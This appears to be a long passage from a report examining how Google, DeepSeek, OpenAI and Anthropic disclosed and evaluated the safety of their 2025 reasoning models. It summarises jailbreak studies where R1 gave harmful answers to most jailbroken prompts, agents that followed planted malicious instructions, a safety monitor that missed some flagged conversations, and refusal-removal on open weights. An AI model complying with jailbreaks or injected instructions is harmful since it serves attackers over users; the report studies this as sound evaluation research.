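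PauseAI UK (2025) raised the issue again in an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, released on 29 August. Sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed it, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. As Fortune reported, they asked Google to:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- publish safety reports on a set timeline for every future release
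- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with exact dates.

The first request directly answered the "experimental" argument. Another signatory, Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that releases a vehicle and asks drivers for feedback when the brakes fail. The comparison is unfair if Google completed its tests before the launch, but in March the only public evidence of that was Google's own statement.

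PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was also worried about other companies, and that it had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. The choice therefore does not show that Google was the worst offender. By then, xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety report.

In its reply to Fortune and TIME, Google described checks by the UK AI Security Institute as "part of our development process", so Fortune's readers could reasonably have concluded that the institute had tested the model before launch. Google also told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after the release on 25 March. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers.

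A test after release comes too late to inform the decision to release, but it can still be useful, because Google runs the model on its own computers and can change its safeguards or withdraw it. TIME did not report what any of the outsiders found, when the other three did their work, or whether the American institute took part.

The British institute still depends on companies' cooperation. In October 2026 a minister said it was evaluating Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When a parliamentary committee asked Google DeepMind's Owen Larter that month whether he supported mandatory rules, he said the company's priority was to work on standards, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic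 told the committee that at least some rules should be mandatory.

### What reporters could do that scorecards could not

Transformer criticised the release within days, while Google could still respond by publishing its results. The AI Safety Index did not grade the model until July, and its evidence sheet did not account for Google's delay in publishing the safety report.

Reporters could also put questions to the company and publish the answers with dates. The Index surveys companies too, but Google DeepMind did not complete the survey for July 2025. Fortune reported that Google promised a "forthcoming" report on 2 April, had still not published it a week later, and left a question about government testing unanswered that month. Without that dated reporting, the disclosure in August would look like routine openness.

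The press coverage was less reliable on the documents themselves. Fortune's August article skips the 17-page version, going from the six-page card straight to the longer report of late June. A reader would think Google took three months to publish any details of its dangerous capability evaluations, when it took about five weeks. Fortune and TIME both dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. Their articles are good evidence of when Google disclosed something, but neither examined the test results in enough depth to show how well Google had tested the model.

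## How was DeepSeek R1 graded without published safety tests?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a research paper about its training, but published no safety results for another eight months. By comparison, Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was three weeks late. Graders had to decide how to treat R1's missing results, and anyone who wanted to know how the model behaved had to test it themselves.

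### What the January paper contained

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) described the model's training and compared the model with o1 and others on about 20 benchmarks of knowledge, coding, mathematics and writing, none of which measures safety.

The paper mentions safety training twice. After teaching R1 to reason, DeepSeek gave it a further round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful, using other models to score some of its answers. DeepSeek scored only the final answer for helpfulness but included the chain of thought when scoring for harmlessness, which was sensible because users can read R1's reasoning. But DeepSeek did not explain what it counted as harmful or report how well the training had worked.

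The paper's other mention of safety concerns a side effect of the training. R1 scored 63.7% on a quiz of factual questions in Chinese, below the 68.0% of DeepSeek's earlier model V3. DeepSeek attributed this to R1 refusing some questions after its safety training, and wrote that R1 would otherwise have scored over 70%. It did not say which questions R1 refused. These accuracy scores are the only figures in the paper connected with safety.

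DeepSeek released seven other models alongside R1, and none of them went through the harmlessness stage. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. The other six were smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on examples prepared with R1. They may have learned some caution from those examples or from their original developers' training, but DeepSeek published no test of this.

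### How graders scored the silence

In its July 2025 evidence sheet, the Future of Life Institute entered "None" under all four kinds of dangerous capability evaluation for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 and Zhipu's GLM-4. All three companies got an F for risk assessment. Meta got a D. It had reported testing Llama 4 for help with weapons and cyberattacks, but gave few details and no figures. This suggests that a company can get a higher grade just by saying it ran tests, though the reviewers may have had other reasons for the difference.

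DeepSeek did better where the grade did not depend on its own disclosures. The Future of Life Institute gave it a D in the Current Harms domain, which relies heavily on outside benchmarks, compared with a D+ for Meta and xAI. DeepSeek's overall grade was an F, with a score of 0.37.

SaferAI, by contrast, left DeepSeek out of its ratings because the company had no safety framework to assess. Omitting DeepSeek kept SaferAI from claiming more than it knew, but it also spared DeepSeek an embarrassing score. xAI, which had published a weak framework, scored 16%, near the bottom of SaferAI's table.

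DeepSeek may have run no dangerous capability evaluations, run them and kept the results private, or shown the results only to Chinese authorities. It probably did run some ordinary safety tests before the release, since it knew how its safety training had changed R1's quiz score. It also later described an in-house set of safety questions that it used to monitor its models. There is no comparable sign that it tested whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon.

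Chinese regulators have probably seen a security assessment covering R1, because China has required one since August 2023 for public AI services that could influence public opinion. These assessments mainly cover forbidden content, so DeepSeek could have passed one without measuring R1's ability to help with a cyberattack.

How much a grader should infer from silence depends on how often companies that do test keep quiet about it. Let *p* be the probability, before looking for a report, that a company tested its model, and let *s* be the probability that a company which tested would publish nothing. A company that ran no tests has nothing to publish, so:

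P(tested, given silence) = *ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose that *p*, the probability that a company tested its model before we account for its silence, is 50%. If only a fifth of the companies that test publish nothing, silence lowers the probability to 17%. If four fifths publish nothing, silence lowers it only to 44%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why silence is weaker evidence that a company did not test in a country where publishing such results is unusual.

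An F is therefore fair as a grade for disclosure but much less certain as a judgment of what DeepSeek did in private. The Index does not clearly separate the two, because it describes the risk assessment domain as a measure of how rigorously companies assess their models. Graders still have a good reason to give no credit when a company publishes nothing. Only the company can easily supply the evidence, and if graders gave an average mark without it, any company with bad results would do better to hide them.

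### What outsiders found when they tested R1

Stanford researchers were among the first outsiders to test R1's safety. A file listing from Stanford NLP (2025) shows that they had run R1 through XSTest by 7 February, 16 days after the date on DeepSeek's paper. XSTest checks whether a model answers harmful questions and whether it refuses harmless ones that sound dangerous. R1 scored 95.3% on XSTest on Stanford's public leaderboard, close to o1's 97.0%. It also scored above 96% on three other Stanford tests, covering dangerous requests, social bias and prompts from earlier red teaming.

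Security researchers reached a much worse verdict because they tried to get around the model's refusals. On 31 January 2025, a team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test using 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With an automated jailbreak method, they got harmful answers from R1 on all 50 prompts and from OpenAI's o1-preview on 26%. Fifty prompts are enough to show that R1's failure rate is very high, because if the true rate were below 94%, R1 would fail on all 50 less than 5% of the time.

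The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It found that R1-0528, an updated R1 from May, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center also tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

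Both testers had reasons to welcome a bad result. Cisco sells products that protect companies from unsafe AI models. The center belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary presented the findings as a warning against relying on foreign AI. These interests could have influenced the testers' choice of tests and how they described the results, but they are a weak reason to doubt the main finding, because DeepSeek itself published a similar one.

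### The safety report in Nature

On 17 September 2025, Nature published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). According to Newsgd, Nature called R1 the first major language model to go through formal peer review. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that DeepSeek added details about safety in response to the reviewers' comments. One reviewer, the machine-learning engineer Lewis Tunstall, called the review "a very welcome precedent".

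Journal reviewers got DeepSeek to publish safety tests, perhaps because the journal could refuse to publish its paper. Months of bad grades could embarrass the company but had not persuaded it to publish the tests.

Most of the new material is in the article's supplement, which has a safety section of about eleven pages. The section first describes the "risk control system" on DeepSeek's website and app. The system compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek's V3 model with eleven safety standards, and V3 judges whether to retract the answer. The standards cover subjects such as weapons, hacking, self-harm and privacy, but also compliance with "local policies". A high score with the system switched on therefore partly reflects compliance with Chinese content rules.

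DeepSeek gave its results with and without this system. For its in-house test, it wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 subjects, from drug crime to academic ethics, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak test, it randomly combined these questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges in over 95% of the cases DeepSeek checked.

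| | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with risk control | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

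The 85.9% is close to the figures from Cisco and the American center, although the three used different prompts and jailbreaks. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that open-source models are particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, and DeepSeek reached much the same conclusion. The table gives that conclusion only limited support. Qwen2.5 is also free to download, yet it did about as well as GPT-4o. V3, which DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1, gave unsafe answers less than half as often as R1. Something more specific to R1, perhaps its reasoning training, must explain most of the difference.

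DeepSeek also described some of its results too favourably. It wrote that R1 handles questions about illegal and criminal behaviour "exceptionally well". That is true of R1 with risk control, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of these questions. Without risk control, R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9%, the highest rate of any model DeepSeek tested.

The averages are misleading too, because they understate the effect of removing risk control. Across six public benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0% with risk control and 85.9% without it. DeepSeek gave separate figures with and without risk control for only one of the six, HarmBench, and used the same scores for the other five in both averages. On HarmBench, removing risk control lowered R1's score from 89.3% to 35.0%. The score without risk control rose to 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought, which means much of the harmful text was in the reasoning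 rather than the final answer. The harmlessness training described in January was supposed to cover the reasoning as well.

DeepSeek blamed the poor HarmBench result on questions about intellectual property, such as requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Those questions can explain only part of the result. About a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text prompts concern copyright, so if DeepSeek used the full set, a model that failed all of those and nothing else would still have scored about 75%.

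The final test used 9,330 questions in 50 languages. DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. R1 scored 74.2% without risk control and 85.9% with it, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that refused every question would be useless but would score 80%, more than R1 without risk control. The results by language are more informative. R1 without risk control scored above 60% in every language, while GPT-4o scored below 60% in two.

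In the main article, Guo and colleagues also described the model they used to score R1's answers for safety during training. They trained this scoring model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, which gave readers some idea of the scale of the safety training.

### What the Nature version left out

All the new tests measure whether R1 will answer a harmful request, not how much its answers would help. A model that gives useless advice about making a pathogen would fail a refusal test but pose little danger, and one that usually refuses could still be very dangerous if its advice is expert. OpenAI and Google tried to measure how much their models could help with dangerous capability evaluations, but DeepSeek published none for biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. It also did not set thresholds for unacceptable risk, include work by outside testers with early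 access, or test whether R1 schemes against its users.

The supplement also gives little information about what DeepSeek knew when it released R1. DeepSeek took the Stanford scores from the public leaderboard in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February, so at least part of the safety work took place after people had begun downloading R1.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a published critique that lists "limited safety evaluations" among the Nature article's faults. The Future of Life Institute seems to have agreed. It stopped collecting evidence for its December 2025 Index seven weeks after the article appeared, yet it still advised DeepSeek to publish system cards and "basic model evaluations". The article's supplement does contain basic evaluations, so this advice was either careless or based on a stricter idea of what counts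 as one. The supplement did help graders who were interested in other subjects. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the supplement's account of V3's training data, including the admission that some web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

### Do open weights make a report less necessary?

DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights and run the model on their own computers. This solved several problems that outside testers of o1 and o3 had faced. Stanford and Cisco did not need an invitation from the developer or have to meet its deadline. They could test the released model instead of an earlier checkpoint, read its full chain of thought and publish whatever they found. Another group could repeat their tests on the same model years later, even if DeepSeek had replaced it on its own service.

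Outsiders can therefore largely make up for a missing report when the behaviour is cheap to test, as with refusals and social bias. They are much less able to do so for dangerous capabilities. For example, a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work needs specialists, volunteers and months of time, and few groups outside the large companies and governments can pay for one.

Outside tests of an open model also come too late to affect its release. When Google learned that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold for cyberattacks, it could still add safeguards because the model ran on its own machines. DeepSeek cannot recall the copies of R1 that users have downloaded. By September 2025, R1 had been downloaded more than 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Newsgd. Those copies come without the risk control system, and anyone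 with modest technical skill can train away the model's remaining refusals.

In the supplement, DeepSeek acknowledged that openly released models can be misused, and it recommended that developers who build services on R1 add a similar risk control system. This is good advice, but a company that set up a service on R1 in February needed it then. The system also wouldn't stop users who want harmful answers, because they would leave it out. On balance, open weights make a report on ordinary behaviour less necessary, but they strengthen the case for evaluating dangerous capabilities before release, when the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

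### Are the criteria unfair to Chinese companies?

The Index is arguably unfair because it rewards practices that developed at American and British companies under little regulation. Those companies write their own safety frameworks, publish system cards and answer surveys partly because no law has required anything else. The Future of Life Institute accepted much of this argument in July 2025, noting that China already regulated advanced AI while the United States and Britain had no comparable law. Under the Index's criteria, a company that follows strict rules and reports privately to its government can score lower than an unregulated company that publishes a long safety document.

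The Future of Life Institute responded by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. In December it reported that binding domestic rules and voluntary national standards for risk management gave Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators. It also credited DeepSeek with helping to set standards for the most serious risks, and noted that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about those risks.

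This is a reasonable correction for indicators where a law requires what other companies do voluntarily. If a company must report serious incidents to a regulator, it would be odd to mark it down for not promising to. But the law is a poor substitute for a published safety report when a model is available worldwide. A hospital in Brazil that wants to use R1 cannot read what DeepSeek told regulators in Beijing, and neither can a researcher studying whether the model helps with cyberattacks.

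Nationality also explains less of the result than the objection suggests. Grok 3, from an American company, had the same row of "None" entries as R1. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is Chinese, yet it signed the Seoul commitments, answered the Institute's survey and let outside evaluators publish their findings without censorship. DeepSeek also published safety results later, when R1 went through peer review, including some that made the model look bad.

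## Did the published tests support the safety claims for o3 and Gemini?

OpenAI and Google, unlike DeepSeek, published dangerous capability evaluations for their reasoning models. OpenAI concluded that o3 did not reach its High threshold in any category, and Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any of its critical capability levels. Both conclusions could be true even if the published evidence for them is weak. Three publications in 2025 examined that evidence: a checklist study of the chemical and biological tests, an essay by Zach Stein-Perlman on the companies' reasoning, and a review of what biological tests can measure by the research group Epoch AI.

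### The STREAM checklist

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, listed the details a reader needs in order to interpret a chemical or biological benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions that yields a score. They took the idea from fields such as medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines set out what researchers should report about a clinical trial. The checklist has six categories:

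- Threat relevance covers which danger the test relates to, which results would rule that danger in or out, and whether the report shows a sample question.
- Test construction, grading and scoring covers the number and type of questions, how the testers wrote the grading standard, and who or what graded the answers.
- Model elicitation covers the exact version tested, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques used.
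- Model performance covers the scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- Baseline performance covers who the human test-takers were and how they scored, or why the developer used no human baseline and what it compared the model with instead.
- Results interpretation covers how the evidence leads to the conclusion, what evidence would have led to a different one, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

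Each item has a list of minimum details for partial credit and a longer list for full credit. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

McCaslin and colleagues designed the checklist to rate the reporting, not the test itself, so a company that fully described a pointless test would score well.

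### Three reports compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They used the 27 June version of the Gemini report, so Google's delay in publishing its first card did not affect the result.

For most tests, two of the three researchers judged every item separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. The Gemini report got a slightly less thorough check because only one researcher had time to assess it before the group meeting. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, so the study can't show whether people who didn't write it would apply it the same way.

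The checklist has 28 items, but some are alternatives. For example, a test has either human graders or an automatic one, and a developer either gives a human baseline or explains why it has none. Counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23 items. At least one of the three reports gave the minimum details for 16 of these, and none did for the other seven. At least one report earned full credit on eight items.

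Individual tests scored much lower than this combined figure. The table shows the results that Reed and colleagues highlight. An item counts if the report met it at least in part.

| Report | Test | Items met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench (biology research tasks), its best result | 11 of 23 (48%) |
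| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests, its joint best | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The totals differ because some items do not apply to every test. For instance, the items about graders do not apply to a multiple-choice test, because marking it requires no judgment. The percentages are therefore only roughly comparable, but Google's highest score is clearly below OpenAI's lowest.

Of the three companies, only Google labelled the uncertainty of its virology scores, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores on that test. Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies could improve quickly by copying one another. Some of the facts the companies left out, such as the number of questions, were already in the papers that introduced the tests.

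Copying would not help with the seven items that nobody met, which include sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and what would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps towards making them, but readers cannot tell whether the questions test memory or the ability to plan.

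Reed and colleagues picked these reports partly because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the industry. They also concede that reasonable people could apply the checklist differently. A difference of one or two items would mean little, but Google's report is behind by more than that.

### The virology test

SecureBio, which develops biological tests for AI models, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to test whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI gave its models an early version with 350 questions and asked them to pick the one correct answer to each. Both o1 and o3 scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better than its predecessor.

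SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format that required them to select all the correct options and none of the wrong ones. This time o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The harder format gives less credit for guessing and for eliminating bad answers. If a question has four options and exactly one is correct, a blind guess succeeds 25% of the time. If one or more may be correct, there are 15 possible answers, and a blind guess succeeds about 7% of the time.

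Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached saturation, the point at which better models stop getting higher scores. This is plausible but uncertain, because a ceiling of 59% would mean that even better models would get about two fifths of the questions wrong. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) argued in a similar case that SecureBio had checked its questions too carefully for half of them to be faulty. The tie may partly reflect chance or the slightly different questions in the early version.

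The format also changes how o3 compares with people. o3 scored about one and a half times as high as the human average of 40% that OpenAI reported. OpenAI didn't describe the people tested or the format they used. In SecureBio's harder format, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, according to Ho and Berg. o3 scored about twice as high.

OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's advice, which appeared after the o3 report, and it did state which format it had used. It was still at fault for not warning readers how the format might affect the comparison. It did better with ProtocolQA, explaining that it had replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic.

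### Gemini and the missing experts

Google published its own biology and chemistry results as scores on six multiple-choice tests. It ran each test 100 times with the answer choices in a different order, which reduced the effects of chance and of any preference for answers in certain positions. But it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the scores had risen but not whether they had reached a worrying level.

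Reed and colleagues added expert scores from three earlier publications to Google's chart. Gemini scored above the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three it may have been within the margin of error. The virology comparison is unfair because Gemini had to choose a single answer, while the experts had taken a harder version of the test. If virology is one of the three tests on which Gemini scored higher, only two of those results are secure.

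This addition changes what the tests can show, because Google wrote that the knowledge they cover is "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A model that fails the tests is therefore probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

How much a pass should worry anyone depends on how many harmless models also pass. Suppose that a tenth of models are dangerous and that all of them pass. If 80% of harmless models pass too, the chance that a passing model is dangerous is:

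0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%

This is hardly more than the 10% assumed before the test. If only 20% of harmless models pass, the same calculation gives 36%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an easy test stops being useful once most new models pass it.

Since Gemini matched or beat the experts, the six tests could no longer support Google's conclusion that the model was below the critical level. That conclusion had to depend on specialists' judgments of Gemini's answers to open-ended questions. The specialists found that Gemini gave accurate and detailed information, some of it potentially usable, but did not "consistently or completely" help with every key stage. Google documented this assessment less fully than the six tests. It did not give the number of questions or specialists, describe how the specialists reached their judgments, or say how inconsistent the help had to be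 for Gemini to remain below the critical level. The STREAM comparison did not score this assessment because the checklist so far covers only benchmarks.

### What result would have changed the companies' minds?

The central argument of *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) is that companies usually do not explain how they get from their test results, which are often strong, to the conclusion that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. They also usually do not say what score would have led to the opposite conclusion. Stein-Perlman analysed such arguments company by company on his AI Safety Claims website, because he thought some experts knew about the problem but nobody had written it up.

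OpenAI's biological tests of o3 are his first example. OpenAI ran four of them:

| Test | o3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Above 20% in every category, for a version without refusal training | No human score |
| Virology troubleshooting | 59% | Average human score of 40% |
| ProtocolQA | Best version above the median expert, others below | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% |
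| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above 63% but no higher than 80% | Strong expert (80th percentile) 63%, expert consensus 80% |

Stein-Perlman summarised the last three tests as o3 matching or substantially outperforming experts. He was right about virology and largely right about tacit knowledge (know-how that people in a field rarely write down). But he overstated o3's performance on ProtocolQA, where only one version beat the median expert and none reached the consensus.

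ProtocolQA could thus have supported OpenAI's view that o3 was close to the High threshold but had not reached it. But OpenAI did not say that the decision depended on ProtocolQA, or that a higher score would have changed it. On the long-form questions, OpenAI said the scores were above 20% without explaining why that figure mattered, then wrote that the test was reaching saturation. Readers have to reconstruct the argument themselves, so Stein-Perlman's main criticism holds even though he overstated his case.

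OpenAI also had a reason to consider o3 safe to release that did not depend on the model's abilities, because it had installed an automatic monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information out of the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them. The simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked, and for those OpenAI relied on additional human monitoring. The result strengthens the case for releasing o3, but it cannot show that the model itself was below the High threshold.

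Google's hacking tests have a milder version of the same problem. On a new benchmark based on real attacks, Gemini solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. These add up to 48 challenges, although Google describes a set of 50. The hard challenges are at the level of an experienced professional, and Google argued that a model that failed most of them had not yet reached the critical level.

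Stein-Perlman accepted that scores this low suggest Gemini was not dangerous, but he objected that Google did not publish its thresholds. The model had passed the alert threshold, but outsiders cannot tell whether reaching the critical level required solving five hard challenges or all twelve. Google also did not say how many attempts Gemini had at each challenge.

Still, the alert shows that Google had chosen at least one threshold and responded when the model crossed it. This counts against the suspicion Stein-Perlman mentioned in a reply to his own post, that test results rarely affect what companies do.

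OpenAI came closest to naming a decisive result in its tests of whether o3 could break into a simulated computer network. In one scenario, the model had to start from a single computer in an online shop and steal sensitive data. In an easier one, it had to take control of a second machine. Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed either scenario alone or with hints, but both succeeded when OpenAI gave them part of the solution as code. OpenAI gave these failures as one reason for its conclusion, so readers can infer that a success without help would have counted against that conclusion. o4-mini came close to completing the easier scenario without help, reaching every intermediate milestone and failing only at the last step.

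OpenAI's other reason was that its models did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional hacking exercises. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Deep Research had solved 70% of these without internet access. OpenAI did not define "sufficiently", so outsiders cannot check the claim.

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post called the argument circular, asking who decides what counts as a good test. The objection is partly fair to raise against his complaints about elicitation, because he and the companies may disagree about how hard a tester should try. It doesn't affect his request that companies explain their reasoning, because OpenAI could choose its own standard, publish it and let others argue about whether it was strict enough.

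### How Gemini's score rose from 0.15 to 0.72

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models because their tests don't bring out everything the models can do. He admitted to picking the worst examples, the clearest of which is Google's test of whether Gemini could speed up AI research.

Google used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that each take a human practitioner several hours. In one, the model has to make a training program run faster without changing the result. Google ran five of the seven tasks and left out the two that need internet access. A score of 1 means the model's solution was as good as a good solution written by a person.

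According to Stein-Perlman, Google first gave Gemini one attempt per task and reported an average score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to count several attempts and got about 0.72. Google's May model card lists 0.73 and attributes the correction to METR's scoring method. All three scores are for the same March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A simplified example shows how the scoring method can have such a large effect. Suppose that a model matches the human solution in 15% of its attempts and makes no progress in the rest. Its average score is 0.15. If it makes eight attempts at each task and the tester keeps the best one, its expected score is:

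1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

Google did not describe its results this way, and real attempts often earn partial scores. But the example shows that both figures can be accurate for the same model.

The choice between the average score and the best-attempt score depends on whether the user can recognise a good attempt. An engineer who wants a faster program can run eight versions, time them and keep the fastest, so the best-attempt score better reflects the help Gemini could give. Someone following instructions for growing a virus cannot easily tell which of eight answers is right, and a failed experiment may waste weeks, so the average is more informative for that person.

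Google corrected the chart and the table but kept the old argument. It still said that Gemini achieved "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" on average, and that its "poor median performance" made a large speed-up of AI research unlikely. Averages and medians of single attempts can be low while the best of several attempts is high, so the text does not strictly contradict the new score. Google's conclusion may also have been right, because doing well on five short tasks is far from automating AI research. But Google did not explain why an almost fivefold rise in the score left its conclusion unchanged.

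Scoring may also explain some of the other results that Stein-Perlman blames on poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for the next, while METR had got 0.51 from the older version. He assumed that Anthropic had done worse at elicitation, but said there might be a good reason for the gap. Anthropic had warned that the scores were not directly comparable. His example from Meta is stronger evidence of poor elicitation. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He still thought the model was not dangerous, but that Meta's tests had not shown this.

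Results on RE-Bench also show that a safety argument based on what a model cannot do can quickly become outdated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page scores models only as passing or failing each task, so its figures are not comparable with Google's. GPT-5 scored 0.30, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97. A company that used this benchmark in 2025 to show that its model could not speed up AI research would need a harder one for a newer model.

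### Does a high biology score mean danger?

Ho and Berg asked how much strong results on the companies' tests should alarm anyone, whereas Stein-Perlman asked why such results should reassure anyone. They looked at eight companies' published biological evaluations and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's.

The reviewers considered the virology test the most informative of the common benchmarks because it covers practical knowledge that a person would need to work with animal viruses. They found the other two less informative. The errors in ProtocolQA were artificially added to published protocols, so an attacker could look up the correct versions. Many questions in the weapons-knowledge test, which Google also used, resembled those in a science quiz.

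People who doubt that chatbots could help make a biological weapon also argue that laboratory work requires manual skill, which people learn by doing and which a written test cannot measure. They add that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg agreed that the companies had barely tested either point, but doubted that the objections were decisive, because virologists do not seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles and quite a few people already have access to suitable equipment.

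Physical laboratory trials with volunteers could provide better evidence, but they would not settle the question. Volunteers might benefit more from a model than a real attacker would, because they have a ready-made laboratory and a simple task. They might also benefit less, because they have less time and are less determined.

Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that a model could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that they made such a risk plausible. Stein-Perlman thought the results "seem to suggest" that o3 did have dangerous capabilities. Neither review thought the scores ruled out danger, and this matters more than their disagreement because OpenAI and Google were the ones making safety claims. The scores are compatible with both danger and safety, so they do not adequately support the claim that o3 was below the threshold, though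 they do not prove it was dangerous either.

Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion from similar uncertainty. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified. At the time of their review, o3 had the highest score on SecureBio's virology test. That score alone does not show that o3 was more dangerous than Claude Opus 4, but it makes OpenAI's decision to classify o3 below High harder to understand without a fuller explanation.

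### Why companies leave things out

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing exactly what a model can do for a weapons maker could help someone build a weapon, and the White House commitments allowed companies to leave such details out. If test questions become public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

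These reasons explain only some of the omissions. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant extra risk at five times that baseline. The threshold was therefore 125%, which nobody could reach unless scores could go above 100%. Anthropic did not say whether they could. Stating the highest possible score would not help an attacker, and neither would stating the number of questions, the range of human scores or the number of runs.

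The case for publishing sample questions is less clear, but a developer can remove the name of a pathogen and still show what kind of reasoning the question requires. OpenAI did this in an earlier study of biological threats. Publishing a single question also poses little risk of spoiling a test.

Companies' best excuse for not naming a decisive result is that they often weigh all the evidence together, so no single score may determine the outcome, and a rigid rule set in advance could turn out to be wrong. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only that a company describe, before testing, a set of results that would suggest the model was more dangerous than expected. They would let the company revise its view later. OpenAI says in its framework that it already uses such "indicative" thresholds internally. If so, publishing at least a rough version would take little work.

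### Faults of the reports and faults of the tests

Some of these criticisms call for better writing and others for better tests. The table gives the most important ones.

| Criticism | Main fault | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Google gave no expert scores | Report | Adding published figures |
| OpenAI did not explain how the virology format affected the scores | Report | A sentence of warning |
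| The single-choice virology format showed no difference between o1 and o3 | Test | The harder format |
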